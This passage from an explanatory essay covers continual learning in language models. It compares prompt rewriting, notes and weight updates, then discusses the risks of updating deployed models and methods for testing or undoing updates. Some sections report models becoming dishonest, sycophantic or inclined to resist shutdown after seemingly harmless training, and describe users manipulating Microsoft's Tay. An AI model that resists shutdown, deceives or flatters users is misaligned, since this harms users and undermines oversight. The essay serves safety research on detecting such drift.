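Andrew Lampinen worries about this kind of limit in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* A model can't fit an unlimited number of notes or retrieved documents into its context window, and a developer can't train it on endless synthetic documents or distil every conversation into its weights. Partly for this reason, Lampinen thinks the sharp division between context and weights may have to be removed.

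Yet Lampinen also doubts that every goal requires continual learning. This seems right, so whether models need to change their weights depends on the goal. A model that only has to prove a theorem can start from the same weights each time, but one that is supposed to become a better colleague over five years probably has to change them, unless the notes it keeps get much better than they are now.

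### Eight ways to update one model

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) directly compared prompts, notes and weight updates. They gave sequences of tasks to one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off. After each stage, they tested it on every task in the sequence, including those it had not yet reached.

The researchers tried eight methods, of which four show the main differences:

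- GEPA uses a language model to rewrite the prompt over and over, and keeps the versions that score best.
- SDFT is a form of self-distillation that changes the weights.
- GRPO is online reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each question.
- Cartridges leaves the original weights alone and trains a compact substitute for a long text, which the model's attention can read like the text itself.

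In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

So a system can lose old abilities without any change to its weights. But part of GEPA's loss may be due to formatting, because each subject required its own answer format and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten to produce a single letter for biology would fail every finance question that needed a number in a box. A sensible user would keep a separate prompt for each subject. Cheng and colleagues' agents similarly did better with separate memories for different kinds of work.

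Two other tests examined what happens when the world changes. The first used facts that had changed on Wikipedia from one month to the next, along with facts that had stayed the same. In the second, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. In the table, Wikipedia scores range from 0 to 1, and one point is 0.01.

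| Method | Wikipedia facts that had changed | Wikipedia facts that had not changed | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Best score, reaching 0.24 | Fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse |
| SDFT | Learned little | Fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62 percent correct |
| GRPO | Up 1.6 points on average, 6.2 at best | No clear damage | Got worse |
| Cartridges | Down 0.8 points on average | Little change | Steady at 55 to 58 percent |

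Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt methods adapt fast but do worse on later tasks, and that distillation accumulates knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts. They consider online reinforcement learning the best weight-update method for changed facts, as long as the reward is reliable. The reward was less reliable for share prices, because whether a price rises in a given month is mostly luck, so GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, often rewarded the model for a lucky guess.

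These conclusions are stronger than the data support. Each month's test had 50 changed facts, so even GRPO's best gain is about three questions, and its average gain is less than one. GEPA had an advantage because it chose its prompts by their scores on changed facts. SDFT's 62 percent appears to be based on 50 reports from a single year, and guessing by coin flip would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6 percent of the time.

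The result for distillation depends partly on how the researchers set it up. Their teacher was the model from the previous stage, so training pulled the student towards the old answers, and the student unsurprisingly had trouble giving up outdated facts. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used self-distillation to teach a model about natural disasters, the teacher could see the new information, and the student learned most of it.

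Many of the Wikipedia edits were also changes in formatting or wording instead of new facts. The researchers therefore made a cleaner version of the test, which gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT no longer damaged the stable facts, but it still didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and a related method called SDPO, which trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones, both scored about 0.22 on the last month's changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Most of the harm in the original test therefore seems to have come from messy data.

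Each stage also involved very little training, with one pass through 500 short questions and answers, or about 16 steps. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to get a model to accept one false claim, so 16 steps were unlikely to be enough for hundreds of new facts.

A last test suggests that written notes and training the weights can both help. Models had to complete chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. The 8-billion-weight model went from zero to 40 percent after training on a larger model's successful attempts. Because the models differ, the figures don't show whether the playbook or the training works better.

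Harrington and colleagues also conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This is probably true of small models, but the comparison didn't include stronger models, which make much better use of notes. In the Wikipedia test, the model received only facts, with no explanation that could guide what else to revise.

### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Even if weight updates prove necessary, developers have several reasons to be slow about them, the most obvious being the cost of storing and running a separate model for each user. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would need 16 million gigabytes, and the best commercial models are much larger. Sharing one set of weights also lets a server process many people's requests together. LoRA add-ons are much smaller, and Transformer compares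 the memory each one needs to that of a short iPhone video, but they suit small changes better than large new skills. Lampinen expects personal updates to become more practical as smaller models reach the same performance.

Updating weights that all users share creates a privacy problem. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2's training data by having the model generate text. A model that trained on its conversations could similarly reveal one user's details to another. A company can delete a note when a user asks, but it can't easily find and remove one person's information from weights that also encode everything else. Keeping each user's updates in a separate add-on would help, because the company could delete the whole add-on.

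Shared updates also let users manipulate the model. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so it's unclear how much the bot had learned. Still, a subtler change than Tay's could go unnoticed for months. Training adds to the risk because a model that might discount a doubtful source in a conversation doesn't reliably do so during training.

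Finally, safety tests describe the version of a model that the developer tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that students of machine learning are taught never to mix training with testing. A model that learns after release breaks this rule, and its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls "loss of certification" the main drawback of updating a released model, ahead of computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and other companies' software tests all refer to one particular file, and someone has to repeat them when that file changes.

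New abilities are a concern as well as bad behaviour. Epoch AI notes that if a model can learn unfamiliar tasks on the job, it becomes harder to rule out dangerous capabilities before release, because the model could acquire them later.

### Side effects of ordinary training data

These worries are more serious because teaching a model about one subject, such as metals, often changes more than its beliefs about that subject. According to Nature Asia, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to programming.

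Insecure code looks suspicious, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used training data that a company might well approve. They trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that were factually defensible but leaned left or right. The model's views then moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. In another experiment, training on food safety made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs about health.

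Graham and colleagues also put some of the same examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The prompt moved the model's views in the same direction, but fine-tuning pushed them further, sometimes producing extreme statements unlike anything in the examples. If this holds generally, a developer could test examples in a prompt before training on them, and so get a warning of where training might lead with little compute.

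Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a person could spot such effects by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, they built a system that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. In one version, a language model writes a description of a dataset, and the system generates about 150 examples from it, trains a small model on them and tests the result. The system then revises the most promising descriptions and tries again.

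This produced 6,575 datasets that each caused one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 86 percent for a leading language model.

Ye and colleagues were looking for such datasets, so the large number doesn't show how often ordinary data has this effect. But they also cite a case in which Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made one of its products, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8. If a company can miss this in training data it chose, it will probably miss it in a stream of users' conversations, unless it has a model check them.

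*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of 100 models, including medical and legal ones in use, found that harmless specialist training often improved a model on some safety tests and made it worse on others. A model's safety results before this training didn't predict its results afterwards. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects also vary between languages, so a developer who repeats the tests only in English could miss a problem in other languages.

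### Notes can change behaviour too

Even with frozen weights, a model that keeps notes can behave differently from the one the developer tested. *Harness-Level Forgetting* describes how changing a prompt, a memory or a tool can break behaviour that used to be reliable, even though the model stays the same. Epoch AI's warning about capabilities that appear after release came from an experiment with frozen models that only took notes.

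Notes are in one respect even harder to test than updates to shared weights. A developer who updates everyone's weights once a week would have one new version to examine, while a million users with their own directories of notes would have a million slightly different systems, and no tester can recreate the months of work that went into each.

But people can read a note, search for it and delete it, while nobody can find the sentence about Zorvathine in a list of changed weights. A note also affects only the conversations in which software loads it. This advantage depends on people being able to read the notes, so it is much smaller when a company stores a model's memory in encrypted form, as OpenAI does with compaction, or when the notes run to thousands of pages that nobody opens.

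*Harness-Level Forgetting* recommends separating the job of proposing a change from the job of committing it. The same precaution makes sense for weights. A model could draft its own lessons, and a different system or a person could decide which to keep.

### Updates that a developer can test or undo

The method in *In-Cell Learning* makes weight updates reversible. Many companies release models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Suppose that three neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so a weight that the file lists as 0.2 can move to 0.23 while the model is running, and rounding will still give 0.2. Liu, Lu and colleagues store new facts only in these gaps. They calculate each working weight as

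w = w₀ + M tanh(u)

Here w₀ is the released value, M is the largest movement allowed, and training sets u. Because tanh is always between −1 and 1, training can never move the weight more than M from w₀. In the example, M is 0.05, and a u of 0.69 gives 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.23.

The update goes in a separate file. If the chemist turns out to be wrong about Zorvathine, the laboratory can subtract the update and get back exactly the model the developer tested, though it would also lose anything else in that update. Keeping an ordinary LoRA add-on separate would allow this too, but confining the update to the gaps also reduced damage to the model's other abilities in all sixteen comparisons where training went normally.

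Models updated within the gaps recalled 83 to 99 percent of a collection of real facts and could sometimes combine facts learned from separate sentences. In a longer experiment, a model with 8 billion weights was taught six subjects in a row. It replayed old material and got a new rounded file with fresh gaps after every second subject. It kept at least 92.8 percent of what it had first learned about each earlier subject. However, the share of new material it learned fell from 76 percent for the first subject to 38 percent for the last in one run. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, dropped by 13.7 points.

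Small changes to every weight can add up to a large change in behaviour. In one failed run, the researchers forced a badly trained update back within the limit for each weight, but the model had become useless at predicting text. So Liu, Lu and colleagues don't claim that the original safety tests apply to an updated model. They offer a way to restore the tested version, but this won't undo anything the model said or did in the meantime.

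Other researchers try to limit changes in behaviour directly. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety training as a kind of catastrophic forgetting and test remedies such as replay and penalties on large changes. *Selective Generalization* compares two of these approaches on a model learning from bad medical advice. It reports that a penalty for moving away from the model's old answers preserved good behaviour better than mixing in examples of it, which slightly backfired. Even the better method somewhat reduced performance on the new task.

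Any of these updates would still need testing, and a developer who updates a model every day can't repeat a full safety review each time. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) propose a quicker statistical test that compares the outputs of the old and new models as they come in, while keeping the rate of false alarms low. The developer sets how large a difference to tolerate. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with only hundreds of prompts.

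A developer also needs to know how much harm a test could miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning copies of a model on training sets of the same size, each with a different share of harmful advice. The researchers mainly compare these copies with one trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. By increasing the share gradually, they can find the smallest amount of harmful advice that their test detects. They also found that switching reasoning on or off could give very different answers, so a developer should test the model with the settings its users will have.

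Quick checks like these find only the changes that someone thought to measure, so they make the most sense for lessons that have already passed some inspection. The laboratory could put the chemist's explanation in a note the same afternoon. The developer could train it into the weights later, after someone had melted a piece of Zorvathine in a freezer and the new version had passed its tests. Cursor releases several versions a day, which shows how short that cycle can get, but a bad autocomplete suggestion is much easier to notice than a slight drop in a model's honesty.
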